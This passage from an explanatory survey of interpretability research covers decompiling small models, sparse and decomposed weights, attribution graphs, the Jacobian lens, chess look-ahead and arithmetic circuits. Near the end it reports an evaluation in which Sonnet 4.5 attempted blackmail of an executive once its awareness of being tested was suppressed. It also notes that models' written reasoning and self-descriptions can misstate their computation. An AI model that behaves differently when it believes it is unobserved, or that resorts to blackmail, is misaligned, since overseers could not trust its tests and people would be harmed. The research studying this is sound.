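Copying shows why generalisation and successful decompilation might go together. A model trained on strings without repeated tokens generalised, and the program recovered from it was the induction algorithm. That algorithm is no longer enough when tokens can repeat, because the current token may have several earlier copies. A model trained to copy random strings of only two symbols did not generalise and could not be decompiled.

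The link between generalising and being decompilable was weaker when the researchers trained ten models per task from different random starting weights. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they could decompile two models although none generalised. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten models generalised but the researchers could decompile only seven.

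A failure to decompile is weak evidence that a model runs no simple algorithm. The programs had to match the models on long inputs, where a model that doesn't generalise may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues retested six models that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs. When the programs had to match only up to 50 tokens, three of the models decompiled. The other three may rely on a mix of heuristics, or on an algorithm that needs real layer normalisation or takes many lines of D-RASP. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in the five formal-language models that generalised but did not decompile.

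Ten models trained to find the most frequent character had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten yielded the same program. This is direct evidence that different circuits can implement the same algorithm, at least in models trained on a single small task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, but think it might contain short subprograms. Induction heads are the obvious candidate for such a subprogram.

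### Training models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

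The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

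The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

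Another circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Unlike the model trained on strings of brackets, this circuit doesn't correct for length. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long enough nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They confirmed this in the full model, and found that long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. They also caused errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These are good tests of the explanation because the researchers used it to predict errors on inputs unlike those they had studied.

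Even so, the circuits are not yet programs that someone could read from the weights alone. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without examples of the task.

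For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total improves both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

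They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

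A small circuit can still misrepresent the model. Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits were sufficient for the tasks and that removing them severely harmed performance. But they acknowledged that replacing the other activations with their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which circuits from weight-sparse models were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

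Later work looked at single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. One weight can still belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Splitting an ordinary model's weights

Parameter decomposition tries to find separate mechanisms in an already trained model. It assumes that the model uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. If researchers could split the weights into parts that the model uses on different inputs, each part might be one step of an algorithm.

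Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, explained an early version of parameter decomposition to Filan (2025) in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. A follow-up, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), states three requirements for splitting a model's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

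Goodfire's current method, VPD, comes from Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c.$$

Each piece measures how far the input $x$ points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Adding a small leftover matrix makes the sum of the pieces exactly equal to the original matrix.

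A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. The remaining pieces should be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. This is stricter than requiring only that they can all be removed at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing but removing one does, so VPD counts both as needed. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changes the output most.

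Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active pieces. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to words like "and", "or" and "but". Making more pieces available did not increase the number in use, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to split one feature into ever narrower ones when they are made larger.

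Most of the pieces in the query and key matrices had weights in every attention head of their layer. That is only weak evidence that a computation is spread over several heads, but Braun and colleagues then studied examples in one layer. If such computations are common, a circuit built from whole heads, like the one for indirect object identification, may put the boundaries between computations in the wrong places.

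The decomposition still loses a lot of the original model's performance. With only the needed pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. With the other pieces removed by random amounts, it did about as well as the original had after 27%. Braun and colleagues cite 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced 24 matrices throughout its model. This comparison is only rough because the two models differ so much in size.

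The decomposition also fails when the adversary has more steps to choose what to remove. The divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.8 with 20 steps to 25 with 160. Braun and colleagues note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but this result suggests that some pieces labelled as unneeded matter in combination.

Another limitation, raised in a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is that VPD would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer that are all active on every token, because it distinguishes mechanisms by when the model uses them. The paper's announcement nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", although the published results are for a small model.

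### Interference weights

Even when a model's units are meaningful, the connections between them can be misleading. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than on one prompt. A virtual weight is a direct connection between interpretable parts of a model. An **interference weight** is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

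Turner and colleagues found a clear example in their one-layer Transformer. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token is "IN", whose largest direct connection favours the output "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse.

The model reached the correct answer, "E", by combining scores from three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position scored "Mrs" highest, the attention path scored "ely" highest, and the MLP path scored "ATION" highest. All three also scored "E" fairly highly, which gave it the highest combined score. Someone who read only the largest weights would have found the three wrong answers and missed "E".

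Turner and colleagues wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. They scored connections on **effectiveness** (how much a connection changes the output) and **helpfulness** (how much the loss rises without it). Calculating helpfulness takes a lot of compute, so they estimated it from samples for the model as a whole.

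A connection's size was a poor guide to both. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths consistently outweighed it. The great majority of the most effective connections in the model were helpful, but at moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful connections were mixed together.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million connections is still about 50 million, many times the number of parameters in the model. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the connections could account for 90% of the total helpfulness, though this ignores the effects of removing many at once. That would still leave about 8 million to read. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better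 score would help much and suggest looking for better units. For instance, one connection between types of word might replace thousands between individual tokens.

### AlgZoo

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested how far full understanding extends by making the models tiny. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, presents a collection of recurrent networks and Transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a set of hidden neurons at each step. The recurrent networks that ARC studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

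| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

The smallest network is easy to follow. In an idealised version that Hilton describes, the two neurons first store the positive and negative parts of the first number, $x_0$. After the second number they hold

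$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

If $h_1$ is positive, the second number is larger, so the network outputs the first as the second-largest. If $h_2$ is positive, it outputs the second. The trained network's weights have the same signs but are not perfectly balanced, so it is wrong on about one pair in 13,000, when the two numbers are almost equal.

For ARC, explaining a network means deriving its accuracy or loss from its weights, without simply running it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Unlike a compact proof, it doesn't have to guarantee anything. The practical one of ARC's two tests for an estimate is whether it is at least as precise as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

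**Full understanding** is a stricter standard, which ARC measures in bits of surprise. Relying on a fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit to an explanation's total, and relying on one that had a one-in-1,024 chance adds ten. Any accuracy that the explanation fails to predict adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. The idea is that a good explanation should not need more coincidences than training can account for. The explanation of the 10-parameter network came to about 40 bits, which Hilton considers a plausible match for the bits of optimisation.

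Checking every case separately worked for the smallest network, but the number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length, and the surprise grows as the number of cases does. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

Some neurons in the 432-parameter network track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one recent number left out. A similar network built by hand, with 22 neurons, reached 99% accuracy. So a good algorithm for the task is known, and parts of the trained network resemble it. But what is known about those parts isn't enough to derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

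ARC's standard is as much of an obstacle as the size of the network. Huang and colleagues reduced the bracket model, which has several hundred thousand parameters, to four lines, but their program only has to agree with the model on 90% of inputs and can leave an elementwise operation as a small neural network. To meet ARC's standard, an explanation must also show why the network is as accurate as it is, including why it makes errors.

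Since January, volunteers have explained more of the 432-parameter network. One found a simple formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another volunteer worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the whole computation to a series of linear ones. The volunteers had not yet turned these findings into the estimate that ARC asked for.

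## Tracing multi-step reasoning and planning in large models

Nobody can yet turn a commercial language model into a readable program, so researchers mostly study one prompt at a time, tracing which intermediate results led to the next token. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for doing this, with case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model released the previous October. For each prompt, the method produces an **attribution graph**, which shows which features influenced other features and the output.

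### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a **transcoder**. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features of which only a few are active at a time, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It can therefore replace the MLP in the model's computation.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

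$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. In a cross-layer transcoder, features can write to later layers, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these features into features in the first layer.

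The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. To explain a prompt, the researchers:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the transcoder's errors.
2. Build a substitute model for this prompt, with the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the attention patterns and normalisation frozen, and the recorded errors added back.
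3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one.
4. Remove features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand, such as all those that stand for Texas.
6. Change these groups in the original model, and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Freezing the attention patterns makes step 3 simple, because the input to each feature is then just a sum of contributions from earlier ones. Feature $s$ contributes

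$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it adds 1 to the "Texas" feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The default pruning removes about nine in ten of the graph's nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

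Other groups can now use the method. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) present the case studies in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples all come from these successes, so they cannot establish how often Haiku works in the ways the paper describes.

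The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, without adding the errors back. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts excluded any that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the substitute works the same way as the original.

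Errors appear in a graph as nodes with no inputs, so influence can't be traced back past them. In one representative graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to features in the substitute and the original. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged more and more in later layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

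Freezing attention also means that the graph cannot explain why a head attended to one position and not another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", the main step of the induction algorithm. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War traces the answer "B" to the letter B, but not to how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

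### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could produce this answer either by finding the state and then the state's capital, or by using a memorised association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

The attribution graph contained the two-step route: features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals.

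The researchers tested the intermediate step more directly by replacing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain the new answer. The model must have a later step that takes a state and finds its capital.

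The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the shortcut exists alongside the two-step route. It is harder to tell how much each contributes in the unaltered model. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and they needed stronger injections to swap in places other than US states, whereas interchange interventions insert activations of ordinary size. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence that the second step exists, but weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on it.

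### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is a useful test of planning because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Haiku began the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the line first and then look for a final word that rhymed and made sense.

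Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. Intervening at any other token did not change the final word. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

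The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which led to the word "like", and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words before the rhyme. The planned ending therefore shaped part of the line, which is stronger evidence of planning than an early guess at the last word would be on its own. But the plan covered one word in one line, and the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

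### Telling search from a shortcut

Planning can involve different algorithms. A model uses **look-ahead** if it represents the consequences of an action and uses them to decide whether to take it. It **searches** if it does this for several possible actions and compares them. A **learned shortcut** maps familiar patterns in the input to an answer without representing the steps in between. Knowing which algorithm a model uses helps predict when it will fail. A shortcut should fail when a familiar pattern is misleading, and a search should fail when the problem needs more steps than the model can carry out.

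No single test settles which of these a model uses:

| Test | Result that favours search | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model new problems | It solves them | A shortcut that generalises well |
| Read future steps from its activations | They are present | Information that later layers ignore |
| Alter a future step inside the model | The current choice changes to match | Look-ahead along a single line |
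| Look for alternatives | Several are present and affect the choice | Separate shortcuts that each favour one option |
| Make the problems longer | Errors start when the steps outnumber the layers | A shortcut that does worse on hard problems |

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, applied several of these ideas to a small model that finds the path from the root of a branching tree to a goal. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order. After training on 150,000 trees, the model was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

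The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose a tree in which A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and the goal is D. An early step copies the start of each connection into the position of its end, so the position for D records that D comes from B. Later layers climb the tree one connection at a time, from D to B and then from B to A. The first move from A is therefore to B.

In a model with $L$ layers, working backwards from the goal reaches the start only if they are at most $L-1$ connections apart. For longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes in parallel to find pieces of the path. If those pieces are not enough, it makes an informed guess. This algorithm has multiple steps but needs little search. At most one node leads to any given node in a tree, so the path backwards never branches.

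### Look-ahead in chess

A chess player has to choose between possible lines of play. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally pairs a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which picks a move in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer Transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that had one winning line and that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not.

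In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the first move. The researchers tested this across the puzzles by replacing Leela's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's destination lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55.

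A shortcut that recognises a common checkmate pattern might also depend on h4, but two further results are harder to explain that way. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the legal moves of one type of piece. When the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that move's destination, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to compute what the piece could do after it arrives.

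Another head often carries information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. A simple probe also predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the probe was applied to a network with random weights.

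Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line, so they showed look-ahead but not search. They also used puzzles chosen because they were likely to require look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

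Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the **logit lens**, which applies a model's output stage to an earlier layer, to see which move Leela would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer's top move was right but the final output's was wrong. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

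The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Steering the network away from its bias toward safe play recovered the right move in 71.7% of them, though this may be partly because steering makes Leela more likely to sacrifice in general. But in 97% of the puzzles, Leela estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the one it chose. Someone who knew only the look-ahead algorithm would have expected Leela to solve these puzzles.

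### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, because it assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the last one. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a correction called the **Jacobian lens**. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

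$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The lens ranks the tokens that an activation tends to make more likely, now or later in the text. The average removes effects specific to one prompt, leaving words that the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

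The lens also assigns a direction to each token at each layer. Researchers can swap two concepts by exchanging the amounts of the activation along their two directions and leaving the rest of it unchanged:

| Prompt | Intermediate concept | Replaced with | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | "8" becomes "6" |
| Couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight | light | "coming fight" becomes "morning light" |
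| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | big | long | the Chinese for "big" becomes the Chinese for "long" |

In a test on 50 two-step factual questions, the swap made the matching answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. The two swaps would take effect at the same depth if the first worked only because the direction for the intermediate concept, such as "spider", already contained some of the answer, "8".

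The lens can also reveal longer calculations within a single forward pass. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers. 42 followed at about 79%, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used these values at the same depths.

### Is it a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a proposal from neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions have a similar function in a language model.

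If they are right, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers elsewhere, or represent them along directions the lens does not pick up.

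The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. Only about 10–15% of this representation's variance lay along lens directions, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of cases. This fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so most of the effect of swapping the rest also passed through those directions.

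Many computations do not depend on these directions. When the model had to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same swap, so it must have used information about the language differently in the two tasks. An algorithm recovered through the lens alone would explain how the model named the author but not how it continued the text.

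The researchers then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers. This reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected tasks such as sentiment classification. The result supports the idea that the directions matter most for flexible reasoning. However, the researchers cannot predict whether a new task will need these directions, and they partly define "automatic" tasks as those that do not.

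The comparison with the brain is limited because broadcasting in the brain is thought to rely on recurrent loops, which a forward pass lacks. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss that question in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and some of their queries led Anthropic to extend the report.

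### Intermediate values and the steps between them

The Jacobian lens shows a model's intermediate values and the layers where they appear, while a circuit or attribution graph traces how the model gets from one value to the next. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21 and 42 but not how the model doubles 21. An attribution graph could include that step, although it would miss any part that depends on where the model attends.

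A list of words also does not show how the concepts relate to each other. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, a person can guess that eight is the number of legs, but the list does not establish this. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

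The lens takes much less work to use than attribution graphs. Its one matrix per layer works for every prompt, whereas each attribution graph covers one prompt and takes considerable time to interpret. Researchers could use the lens to find candidate variables and then use patching to work out the steps between them.

Nonsensical readings can come from the way the lens is computed as well as from obscure representations in the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions have very noisy gradients that distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably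 than the original lens.

### Reasoning that continues in writing

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at length. Each attribution graph explains one token, so explaining a 2,000-token solution in full would take 2,000 graphs and an account of how they fit together.

When a model runs an algorithm across many forward passes, some of the variables are words in the text. Others can be activations at earlier positions, which later passes read through attention. Haiku's plan for a rhyme was stored this way, in activations at the line break and not in the text. A model's written solution can therefore omit part of the procedure even if every sentence in it is true.

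A Transformer can find a path in a tree by writing out intermediate steps instead of computing them in successive layers. Brinkmann and colleagues' model climbed the tree within a forward pass, using roughly one layer per connection. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer Transformers, which have to write down each step. To get from the root to the goal, such a model first writes the path from the goal back to the root and then writes it in reverse. Each written node is an input to the next step, so replacing it with another should change what follows.

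Indirect evidence suggests that written steps play a similar role in a large model. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions from Sonnet 4.5's activations, its performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They suggest that the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in its workspace. But they did not alter the text, so the experiment does not identify which written steps mattered.

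To test a step, a researcher can change it and let the model continue. If a wrong number in the third line leads to a matching error in the answer, the model used that line. If the answer stays the same, the line may have been unnecessary, or the model may have recalculated the correct value. Deleting a line has the same weakness as ablating an attention head, since the model may compensate. Changing the words also changes the activations at those positions, which may store information that isn't in the words. Patching only the activations while keeping the text fixed would help separate the effect of that information from the effect of the words.

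The order of the text can also differ from the order of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku once started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce it. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the target is 4, the model can simply write 0.8 as the result of the previous step. A reader would wrongly think that the model had derived the 4 from the 0.8. A model's description of its own method is no more reliable. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed a different procedure.

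A model can reason about one thing while writing about another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the calculation did not appear in the copied sentence.

A model's written remark and its decision sometimes have a common cause. In a test scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The intervention removed the internal representation of these concepts as well as most of the written remarks, so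 the remarks themselves may have had no effect on the decision. Testing whether they did would require removing them while leaving the internal representation in place.

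## When several algorithms fit the same model

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how language models add small numbers, one of them based on Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59. All three have experimental support, so researchers need to know whether they conflict and, if so, what evidence could distinguish between them.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, their main example, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token.

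The researchers used activation patching to find a circuit for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. In these circuits, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs compute the answer. The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and measured how close the right answer's logit came to the highest one. The circuits scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with all its activations averaged and 1 is the intact model.

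About 200 neurons per layer were enough in the second half of the model, and many of them follow a simple rule. On "226 − 68", one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to an even first number. No single neuron picks out 158, but together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this unordered collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

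An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

The matching was fairly loose. The researchers drew up the list of heuristics by looking at neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the problems a heuristic covers. The account is also little help in predicting which problems the model will get wrong. The researchers expected the model to fail where few heuristics applied, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, though these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

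### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers found that the residual stream at a number $a$ is close to

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right],$$

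where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. With only one period $T$, this would be a helix: as the number grows, the point goes round a circle and also moves along a line.

They propose that the models add with the Clock method known from modular addition, by turning each circle. For 36 + 59, the turns are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, ignoring full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | the sum is odd |
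| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | it is 95 or 195 |

The straight-line part distinguishes 95 from 195. The slowest circle would be enough if the model stored it exactly, but the faster circles help when the slowest one is noisy.

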